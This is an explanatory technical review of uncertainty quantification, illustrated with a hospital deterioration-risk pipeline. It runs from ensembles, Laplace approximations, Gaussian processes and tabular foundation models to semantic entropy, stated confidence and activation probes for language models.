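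The Laplace approximation measures the curvature of a trained network's loss, meaning how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The gentler the rise, the wider the range of weights that fit the data about equally well. The method treats the weights as normally distributed, with the inverse of the curvature as their covariance. A single weight with a curvature of 25 has a standard deviation of √(1/25) = 0.2.

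Most users apply this only to the network's last layer, which keeps the calculation small. If a patient's score is 2, for example, the predicted risk is 0.88. If uncertainty in the weights gives that score a variance of 4, averaging over the possible scores lowers the risk to about 0.78. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites tests in which this version was competitive with ensembles on calibration and needed negligible extra computation. However, the earlier layers stay fixed, so if they give an unusual patient the same internal values as a typical one, the method adds no extra uncertainty.

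### Splitting the total into noise and ignorance

The earlier split of entropy into noise and disagreement takes this form for M models:

H[average risk] = (1/M) Σ H[risk from model m] + I

The disagreement term I is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. Three ensembles with the same average risk show how it behaves, in bits:

| Members' risks | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
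|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 0.4, half 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, more training data would not help with a patient for whom all ensemble members predict 0.5, but could help with one for whom they split between 0.1 and 0.9. Mutual information is close to zero when the members split between 0.4 and 0.6.

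*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that this reading mistakes estimates of the two uncertainties for the uncertainties themselves. The average entropy is the model's current estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be far off. Suppose a new ward has no records yet, and the hospital treats every deterioration rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average risk is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Under the formula, 0.72 bits of this are aleatoric and 0.28 are epistemic. But if no patient on the ward ever deteriorates, more records would eventually remove the whole bit. The paper reports large errors of this kind even in very simple models that can be solved exactly.

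*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the formula can also conflict with the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Suppose all the hospital's records come from general wards and contain no information about what drives deterioration in dialysis patients. More general-ward records would not reduce the uncertainty about a dialysis patient, though a few dialysis records might. The formula classes this uncertainty as epistemic, but the definition excludes it. The hospital therefore cannot use a single epistemic number to decide whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

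Ensemble disagreement may not measure the mutual information correctly. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem where the true value was 0.368 nats (entropy in natural-log units). During training, the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because all the members had learned the same hedged answer, although the epistemic uncertainty remained. In a different setting, disagreement depended on the scale of the random starting weights. Young built both problems to make these effects visible, and ordinary ensembles probably fall between them.

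An inaccurate estimate can still put cases in a useful order. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from regret, the extra loss a predictor incurs compared with the best possible predictor. For an exact Bayesian model, the mutual information is the expected regret under the log score. They prove that the best score for deciding which cases to reject has the form

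(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic, with λ between ½ and 1

If the hospital only wants to minimize errors among its automatic decisions, λ is ½. This ranks cases in the same order as total uncertainty, so the split is unnecessary. If it wants to hold back the cases that a better predictor would handle better, λ is 1. The proof uses the true values of both parts, which a real pipeline has to estimate. A common complaint is that the two estimates often rise and fall together. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true values may too, for example if a predictor errs mostly on ambiguous patients.

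Whether mutual information ranks cases well depends on the purpose:

- For spotting unfamiliar inputs, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found it the most reliable of three epistemic measures on images. With boosted trees the advantage is less clear. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) found that it was not always the best score for them, although it clearly was for neural networks. The likely reason is that unfamiliar cases often land in tree groups containing mixed outcomes, which raises the average entropy as well.
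- For choosing which cases to label next, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it beat total entropy. Hofman and colleagues found the opposite on two tabular datasets, where total uncertainty consistently did better. No method there beat the simple rule of labelling cases whose two most likely classes had the closest probabilities.

A hospital using boosted trees therefore has little reason to prefer mutual information over total entropy when deciding which patients to send to a doctor.

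### Variance and quantiles for numerical forecasts

For a forecast such as blood lactate in six hours, a neural network can output a mean μ and a variance σ² from the same inputs. Training minimises the log loss of a normal distribution, which is, up to a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a variance that is larger than necessary, and the second penalises a small variance when the error is large. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. For an error of 2, it is 2.0 with σ = 1, 1.19 with σ = 2 and 1.51 with σ = 4. The extra output adds almost no computation, but it estimates only the noise, and a normal distribution fits badly when a few patients have very high values.

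An ensemble of such networks adds the missing part. Its total variance is the average of the members' variances (noise) plus the variance of their means (disagreement). If two members forecast 2.0 and 3.0, each with a variance of 0.25, both terms equal 0.25, and the combined forecast has a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.7.

Quantile regression avoids assuming any particular distribution. It fits a value q that the outcome should fall below with probability τ, by minimising the pinball loss:

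- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

With τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 when q is 1 below the outcome and 0.05 when q is 1 above it. The average loss is smallest when about 5% of outcomes lie above q. Fitting the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles gives a 90% interval, but usually requires one model per quantile. Separately fitted quantiles can cross, so that the lower limit exceeds the upper one. Extreme quantiles also depend on few patients, so their coverage may be wrong without a conformal correction.

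Boosted trees can predict either a full distribution or quantiles. The two approaches ranked close together in *ScoringBench* (2026), where NGBoost, which fits a normal distribution with boosted trees, had a mean rank of 39.8 and quantile regression with the boosted-tree package XGBoost had 42.0. In *Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression* (2026), quantile regression with LightGBM, another boosted-tree package, had an average coverage error of 4.3 percentage points for 95% intervals over eleven datasets. The paper's own method, which uses boosted trees to turn random noise step by step into plausible outcomes, had the best forecast distributions on nine of those datasets. An ensemble of neural networks did best on the other two.

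### Gaussian processes and distance scores

A Gaussian process predicts a number for a new case from that case's similarity to known cases. If the cases are patients, a function called the kernel gives the similarity k between two of them, which falls as their measurements move apart. The prediction combines the known outcomes according to these similarities, and its variance is smaller when similar cases are available. Suppose there is one training patient, whose outcome was measured without noise, and k is 1 for patients with identical measurements. The variance of the prediction for a new patient is then 1 − k², which is 0.19 for a very similar patient with k = 0.9 and 0.99 for a dissimilar one with k = 0.1.

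The standard computation time grows with the cube of the number of training cases, so doubling the number of patients makes it about eight times as long. The results also depend on the kernel. If the kernel treats two patients as similar when their outcomes have little in common, the interval will be too narrow. Choosing a suitable kernel becomes harder as the number of measurements grows.

Distance scores answer only the narrower question of how unusual a patient is. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training patients. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient's measurements x lie from the training average μ, and takes into account the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the measurements vary together:

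d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose heart rate and breathing rate have a correlation of 0.8. A patient 1.5 standard deviations above average on both gets a distance of 1.6. A patient 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other gets 4.7, because that combination is rare. Both scores take little compute and work alongside any predictor, including boosted trees. They are not probabilities, and an unusual value raises them even when the measurement is unrelated to deterioration. Some neural networks build distance into the prediction itself. One of these, SNGP, needs only one run per patient, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes its calibration as strong.

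### Tabular foundation models against boosted trees

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. The hospital supplies its labelled patients together with the new ones, and the network outputs probabilities in one run without further training. Models such as TabPFN and TabICL learn to approximate the Bayesian average directly, with the synthetic tables acting as the prior. This approach needs a lot of memory. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, had to split up the work and reduce the training set to run one model, LimiX, on 11,807 rows with a 47 GB graphics processor.

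*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of these foundation models with older methods on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets. It used at most 10,000 rows from each dataset, half for training and half for testing, with five different splits. All 11 ranked ahead of every older method, including XGBoost, on accuracy and Brier score, and ten did so on ECE. For numerical forecasts, their 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes. XGBoost's intervals were the widest but covered far less than 90%. Averaging several runs of a foundation model improved accuracy but did not consistently improve calibration.

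*High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion from 112 classification datasets. The four foundation models had AUROCs of 0.874 to 0.890, against 0.862 to 0.864 for three boosted-tree packages. The study then turned each model's probabilities into sets of possible classes meant to contain the true class 90% of the time, and grouped the test cases by set size. In the worst group, coverage (the share of sets that contained the true class) was 0.49 to 0.52 for the foundation models and 0.53 to 0.54 for boosted trees. The gap was much larger on 20 synthetic datasets with heavy noise, where coverage was 0.61 for the foundation models and 0.84 for boosted trees.

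The two studies overlap in the models they tested, so newer versions alone cannot explain the disagreement. Their measures differ more, since ECE averages over all cases while worst-group coverage can depend on a handful of them. Worst-group coverage may also penalise accurate models, because when a classifier is right more than 90% of the time, this type of prediction set can be empty for some patients, and an empty set never contains the true label. The definition in De Melo Costa and colleagues does not exclude empty sets. Their results are a good reason to check subgroups, especially in noisy data, but weak evidence that boosted trees give better probabilities overall.

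A Gaussian process can still make better numerical forecasts than a tabular foundation model when there is little data. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gaussian process with TabPFN v2.5, using default settings and mainly mathematical test functions. On a function that suited its kernel, with 100 training cases, the Gaussian process had an interval score of 0.11, compared with 2.46 for TabPFN (lower is better). On a less suitable function with 400 cases, the Gaussian process scored 1.59 and TabPFN scored 0.50. With 1,600 cases and 40 inputs, the Gaussian process took about eight minutes on a CPU, while TabPFN took two minutes on the same CPU and five seconds on a GPU.

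### What happens when the data shift

A predictor may meet different patients after a hospital opens a new unit or changes its admission rules. The methods respond differently:

| Method | Typical behaviour on unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|
| Own probability | Can stay close to 0 or 1 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement often grows, but members can share a mistake |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement often grows too little |
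| Variational Bayesian network | Usually does worse than an ensemble |
| Last-layer Laplace | Uncertainty grows only if the last layer's inputs look unusual |
| Predicted variance | Extends a noise pattern learned from familiar patients |
| Quantile regression | Extends the learned limits, so coverage can fall |
| Gaussian process | Interval widens with distance, up to a limit set by the kernel |
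| Distance score | Rises for harmful and harmless changes alike |
| Tabular foundation model | Can fail without warning, because pretraining assumes no shift |

Blørstad and colleagues tested some of these on California housing data. They kept extreme values of the two most influential features out of training and put those cases in the test set. If a predicted variance is right, it should on average equal the mean squared error. Their published figures allow this rough comparison:

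| Method | Mean squared error after shift | Average predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Single network | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The single network's variance was about seven times too small, and the ensemble's was about thirteen times too large. Overestimating uncertainty is usually safer, but it would send many patients to a doctor unnecessarily. Dropout's variance was closest to correct, despite its reputation for overconfidence. The single network still had the best interval calibration on this dataset, probably because coverage counts every case equally while a few extreme cases dominate the averages. On diabetes data, the same kind of shift barely changed the errors or the uncertainty.

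Distribution shift can also degrade foundation models. Loza and colleagues tested nine of these models on three real datasets with built-in shifts and found AUROC drops of 0.003 to 0.060. The largest drops were in predicting high blood lead in children, where the training and test households differed in poverty level. They measured only ranking, so the effect on calibration could be larger or smaller.

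*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alarm for these models that needs no outcomes from the new patients. The method briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set of familiar patients. These aims conflict if the new batch is also familiar, which keeps the loss on the labelled set high, but they conflict less if the batch is very different, so the loss falls. The same retraining is run beforehand on K familiar batches, and the alarm sounds when the new loss is lower than all but a chosen share α of the losses from those trials. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% with α = 0.05 and K = 99.

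On 14 datasets, the alarm matched or beat 15 other scores at detecting harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. However, for their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to tune the learning rate. A hospital would not have such data, and the false-alarm guarantee does not cover this procedure. They also tested a version of TabPFN pretrained on data that change over time. Performance was measurably worse on three datasets, and every harmful shift remained harmful. Because the alarm applies to a whole batch, the hospital would still need a distance score or an ensemble to flag a single unusual patient.

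## Estimating a language model's uncertainty from token probabilities and repeated answers

Few organisations could afford to train several large language models to build an ensemble. It is cheaper to estimate uncertainty from a single model, using the probabilities of the tokens it writes and how far its answers agree when it gets the same question several times.

### Scores from a single answer

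The simplest score is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, −log p(answer | prompt). It penalises long answers, since if each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer has a probability of 0.28.

Length normalisation divides the logarithm by the number of tokens L:

−(1/L) × log p(answer | prompt)

This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. However, the mean can stay high even when one word is doubtful. Suppose a twelve-token answer gives the number of litres of oxygen the patient needed. If the number has a probability of 0.3 and the other eleven tokens have 0.99 each, the geometric mean is still 0.90, although the doctor mainly wants to know the number.

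Token entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model did not choose. It is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in the answer. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy at that position is 1 bit when one alternative has the other half and 3.8 bits when fifty alternatives share it equally. The chosen token's probability alone does not distinguish these cases.

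Scores based on token probabilities need no extra calls to the model, but some services don't provide those probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which compares 16 uncertainty methods, could test OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only with methods that don't need them.

Paraphrases cause a deeper problem because they raise the measured uncertainty even when the meaning is the same. Suppose the hospital asks how a patient's mental state changed overnight, and the model gives "confused" a probability of 0.5, "disoriented" 0.3 and "drowsy" 0.2. The entropy is 1.49 bits. But "confused" and "disoriented" mean nearly the same thing here. Merging them leaves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, so about half of the measured uncertainty was about which word to use.

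### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Sampling several answers shows how stable the model's answer is. If the prompt allows only "yes", "no" or "not stated", the pipeline can count how many samples match the answer it plans to use. Researchers call this agreement self-consistency. If the answers are free text, the pipeline must first determine which ones mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, adds such a test:

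1. Sample several answers, usually about ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. Compare them with an entailment model, a smaller network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other.
3. Add up the probability in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group totals.

The test runs in both directions because "confused and feverish" implies "confused", but "confused" does not imply "confused and feverish".

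Suppose ten answers to the question about mental state all have different wording. Seven report new confusion, two report drowsiness and one reports no change. If every sample counts equally, the groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 bits if they had ten different meanings. Without the grouping step, it would also be 3.32 bits in this example, because no two answers have the same wording.

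The entropy depends on how the entailment model groups the answers. Wrongly separating one of the seven confusion answers from the other six raises the entropy to 1.57 bits, while wrongly merging drowsiness with confusion lowers it to 0.47 bits.

Semantic entropy also applies to the question as a whole, so the lone "no change" answer gets the same 1.16 bits as the majority answer. Xia and colleagues found this kind of weakness in most of the confidence methods they tested. A pipeline that needs a score for one answer can instead use the share of sampled answers in that answer's group, which is 0.7 for "new confusion" and 0.1 for "no change".

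### Counts, probabilities and similarities

The calculation above is discrete semantic entropy, which counts samples, so it works with services that don't return token probabilities. The original version weights the samples by probability. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, divide each sampled answer's probability by the total for all the samples, then sum the results within each group. If the three groups received 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the entropy would be 0.75 bits instead of 1.16.

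Strict groups ignore partial similarity. "Drowsy" is closer to "confused" than "no change" is, but all three count as equally different. Similarity scores avoid this by giving each pair of answers i and j a number sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. For M answers, the degree score is

1 − (Σ sᵢⱼ) / M²

where the sum includes each answer's similarity of 1 with itself. With a similarity of 1 inside the groups and 0 between them, the example gives 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.46. A related score uses the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix and works like a count of meanings that need not be a whole number. It equals 3 in the example, and drops if "drowsy" is partly similar to "confused". Kernel language entropy computes an entropy from the whole matrix. As Raveendran and colleagues point out, it can show that answers vary without showing which groups they form.

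Raveendran and colleagues' own method keeps the groups but replaces the entailment model with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A clustering algorithm groups nearby embeddings, and each group has a real answer at its centre that staff can read. On four older models with about seven billion parameters each, the method ranked answers about as well as ordinary semantic entropy. But they used correctness labels to tune two thresholds for each model and dataset, which ordinary semantic entropy does not need. Their search for the number of groups also starts at two, so it can split ten paraphrases of one answer into separate groups.

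### Correcting for a small sample

Ten samples often miss some of the answers a model might give. An answer with a probability of 5% is absent from 60% of sets of ten, so entropy calculated from the answer counts is too low on average.

The Chao–Shen estimator, which ecologists use to measure species diversity, corrects for this using the number of groups with only one member. The example has one such group among ten answers, so the estimated chance that the next answer has a new meaning is 1/10. The estimator multiplies the observed shares by 0.9, then gives rare groups extra weight to account for similar groups that the sample missed. This raises the estimated entropy from 1.16 to 1.45 bits.

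*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) instead estimates the missing probability by first estimating how many meanings the sample missed. It then solves for the missing probability m at which a sample of this size would, on average, miss meanings with a total probability of m. In simulations with ten samples and more than ten equally likely answers, this reduced the root-mean-square error of the entropy estimate from 1.39 to 0.49.

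The correction made little difference to ranking. McCabe and Huang tested it on five models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. SENECA and four other corrected estimators had slightly higher AUROCs than plain semantic entropy, and differed from one another by less than 0.001. A variant of SENECA that accounts for the similarity of answers did better, but the eigenvalue score alone did better still. Ranking depends only on order, and a more accurate entropy estimate may not change the order. If all the samples fall into one group, SENECA makes no correction and the entropy stays at zero.

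### Combining probability with agreement

Some scores use both signals, such as CoCoA, which multiplies the chosen answer's token-based uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the samples. Suppose the chosen answer is "new confusion", with a probability of 0.5, and three of ten samples disagree with it. The score is −ln 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the chosen answer is instead "no change", with a probability of 0.05, and nine of the ten samples disagree with it, the score is 2.70. Unlike semantic entropy, CoCoA distinguishes the two answers. But if every sample agrees with the chosen answer, the second factor is zero and a low token probability has no effect.

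Semantic density measures how much of the samples' probability belongs to samples close in meaning to the chosen answer. It weights each distinct sample by its length-normalised probability. A sample counts fully if it is equivalent to the chosen answer, half if it neither supports nor contradicts that answer, and not at all if it contradicts that answer.

### Checking the claims in a long answer

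Semantic entropy works badly for long answers. Two summaries of the same notes rarely imply each other, because each includes details that the other leaves out. The method could therefore put ten accurate summaries in ten separate groups, which gives the maximum entropy.

Sampling can still help if the pipeline compares answers claim by claim. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a well-known method of this type, as comparing one target answer with several other sampled answers and combining the results into a score. In the hospital, the language model could write one summary for the doctor and ten more for comparison. The pipeline would split the doctor's summary into claims and check each one against the other ten summaries.

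| Claim | Support | No mention | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New confusion overnight | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Antibiotics started | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Patient wears a hearing aid | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

The score is the share of summaries that contradict the claim plus half the share that do not mention it. The claim about the hearing aid gets the most doubtful score, although the other summaries may have omitted it only because it was unimportant. The hospital should therefore record contradictions and omissions separately, and check claims with several contradictions against the notes first.

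Ou and colleagues included SelfCheckGPT in their experiments on trivia, arithmetic and code, but the results provide little evidence of how well the method finds errors in clinical summaries.

### Which scores rank answers best

No method was best in every case. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on five models, using trivia questions from TriviaQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K and programming problems from HumanEval. The degree and eigenvalue scores had the best overall rank when the models answered directly. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the degree score had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.62 for sequence probability. With Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, sequence probability was the best of the three at 0.85, against 0.76 for the degree score and 0.75 for semantic entropy.

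*Why Don't You Know?* also found little benefit from sampling when answers are short. It tested four open models and GPT-4.1 on 539 factual questions, each with one correct answer and a one-sentence reply requested. Each method was scored on how well it ordered the answers by uncertainty, where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. Averaged over the models, semantic density scored 0.64, semantic entropy 0.59, token entropy 0.59 and sequence probability 0.58. In this test, semantic entropy did about as well as the last two measures, which need only a single answer's token probabilities.

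Both comparisons used models that are small or no longer recent, so the exact ranking of the scores may not hold for the strongest current systems. A hospital would have to compare a few scores on its own questions.

### A good ranking can come with a poor probability

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calls semantic entropy a heuristic score, meaning that it only needs to correlate with correctness. Semantic entropy is measured in bits and must be converted to a number between 0 and 1 before its expected calibration error (ECE) can be computed, so the ECE depends on the conversion as well as on the score.

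The results that Ou and colleagues report for semantic entropy with Llama 3.2 1B show how far ranking and calibration can diverge:

| Task | How the model answered | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Directly | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| TriviaQA | After written reasoning | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K | Directly | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | After written reasoning | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| HumanEval | Directly | 0.52 | 0.39 |

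When the model answered trivia questions directly, the score ranked answers fairly well but differed from the actual accuracy by 45 percentage points on average. Asking the model to reason first hardly changed the ranking but reduced this gap, the expected calibration error (ECE), by four fifths. A hospital that set a threshold using one prompt could therefore get very different decisions with the other.

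Judging from other figures in the study, the model got only about 3% of the arithmetic problems right when it answered directly, so there were few correct answers to rank. With reasoning, it got about 7% right. Always reporting zero confidence would then give an ECE of about 0.07, so semantic entropy's ECE of 0.06 is not evidence that its confidence is useful.

For code, the entailment model may be part of the problem. It was trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, and may label two programs as different when they do the same thing but are written differently.

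### Several right answers and unclear questions

Samples can disagree even when the model knows the correct answers. Suppose the hospital asks for one sign of infection in the notes, and the notes record four. A model that names each equally often has a semantic entropy of 2 bits, even though every answer is right.

Entropy can be low even when a question is unclear. "Has it improved?" could refer to the patient's breathing or confusion, but if the model always assumes "it" means breathing, the sampled answers agree.

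*Why Don't You Know?* measured both effects by rewriting each of its 539 questions in two ways, one with several valid answers and one made unclear by leaving out necessary information. On the questions with several valid answers, semantic entropy's average ranking score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.74 to 0.24, perhaps because a larger model has learned more of the valid answers and spreads its probability over them. When the test mixed unclear questions with the original ones, the average was 0.44. No model produced a request for clarification for more than 4% of the unclear questions.

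The hospital can avoid much of this by writing narrower prompts. For example, the question "Do the notes from the last 24 hours record new confusion?" has one right answer.

### What the extra calls cost

The table is for a pipeline that already has one answer and samples ten more. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair for entailment in both directions takes 90 checks.

| Method | Extra language-model calls | Needs token probabilities | Entailment or similarity checks |
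|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability or token entropy | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | No | Up to 90 |
| Probability-weighted semantic entropy | 10 | Yes | Up to 90 |
| Degree or eigenvalue score | 10 | No | Up to 90 |
| CoCoA | 10 | Yes | At least 10 |
| Claim checks on a summary with eight claims | 10, plus 1 to split it | No | 80 |

Four questions about each of 500 patients would add 20,000 calls. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. Grouping the answers can also be slow. McCabe and Huang estimate that their language-model experiments took 30 to 35 hours of GPU time, while the grouping took about three days on a CPU.

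### When the model repeats the same error

The main weakness of agreement scores is that a model can give the same wrong answer each time. Suppose a nurse writes "A&O×1", meaning the patient is alert but oriented to only one thing, usually their own name. If the language model takes this to mean "alert and oriented", it may answer in all ten samples that the patient is not confused. The entropy is then zero, and more samples would only make the wrong answer look more reliable.

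Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's answer at temperature zero, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. Using four models and two sets of questions, they tested how well several scores separated correct answers from each type of error. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is no better than chance and often worse.

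Some of that drop was inevitable because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed, and a score based on agreement had little chance of finding them. The results for token probabilities are more informative because the selection did not use them. Their AUROC also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. The models often gave their repeated errors high probabilities too, so adding token probabilities to an agreement score offers limited help in detecting these errors.

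Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more errors that were repeated across samples. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes, and agreement scores miss a larger share of that model's mistakes as a result.

A different language model can help catch repeated errors, because models often repeat different ones. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. The hospital could put its most important questions to a second model from another developer and send disagreements to a person. This would not catch an error in the notes themselves. If a nurse recorded the confusion in the wrong patient's chart, both models could give the same wrong answer in every sample.

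## Asking the language model for its confidence, and reading it from internal states

Sampling ten extra answers takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't detect errors that the model repeats every time. A pipeline can instead prompt the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. This number is the model's stated confidence. If the pipeline has access to the model's internals, it can also estimate confidence from the values the model computes as it processes the text.

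### Ways to ask

The simplest approach is to ask for an answer and a confidence score in the same prompt. For example, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose one of four options and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. The hospital could ask whether the notes record new confusion and get back "yes, 85". Asking for the score adds a few tokens but no extra call.

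The pipeline can also request the confidence in a separate call that contains the question and the finished answer. This uses more compute, but the request cannot change the answer because the original prompt stays the same.

If the possible answers are fixed, the model can give a probability for each one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used this method for multiple-choice questions and divided each probability by the total when the total was not 1. This prevents contradictory answers from both getting 0.9. If the hospital's model gives "yes" 0.7, "no" 0.3 and "not stated" 0.2, the total is 1.2 and the confidence in "yes" becomes 0.58.

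In a fourth method, P(True), the pipeline shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token. If these are 0.72 and 0.18, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. This requires access to token probabilities. Unlike the probability of the answer itself, P(True) does not fall just because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

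*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared P(True) with a stated percentage and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". It tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on four-option exam questions. In ordinary chat use, P(True) had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with the percentage and 0.45 with the scale. The models had to rate all four options, three of which were wrong, so these ECEs are not comparable with those from tests that rate only the chosen answer.

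### How the prompt changes the number

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented the same answers both as the model's own earlier reply and as text from the user. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with the percentage and 27 with the verbal scale. Attributing the answers to the user lowered the average ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

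The hospital could use this method without retraining. But three quarters of the answers in the test were wrong, so almost any change that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The benefit would probably be smaller for answers the model chose itself, because more of those are right.

It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked two models for their chance of solving a problem before they tried it, then showed them their finished answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

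| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

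Asking afterwards usually gave better results, most clearly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, where its earlier confidence ranked problems no better than chance. On logic puzzles, however, both its calibration and its ranking got worse, possibly because a written solution can look convincing even if a step is wrong. A pipeline that uses early confidence to decide whether a case needs a stronger model therefore needs a separate test of that confidence.

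Language can also affect calibration. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages the ECE was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability. Kale found that calibration changed little when questions were translated from English into Marathi, but was much worse on 201 questions about local events in Marathi-speaking areas. A hospital's own abbreviations and ward names may be as rare in the training data as those events, so a model could be less well calibrated at the hospital than on general benchmarks.

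### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether an answer is correct. The usual choice is a logistic regression, which *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

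p(correct | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations from one layer, w is a learned weight for each of them, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical procedure for training one:

1. Take one correct and one incorrect answer to each question.
2. Run the model on the question followed by each answer, and save every layer's activations at the last token.
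3. Train a separate logistic regression for each layer.
4. Keep the one with the highest AUROC on a separate set of questions.

Some versions need very little data. The one in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) calculates its weights as an average over fifty labelled examples, without fitting.

A probe adds almost no computation per answer, because the model calculates the activations anyway. But most commercial services do not return activations, so the hospital would usually have to run an open-weight model itself. The hospital would also need labelled answers to train the probe, and would have to train a new one whenever it changed the model.

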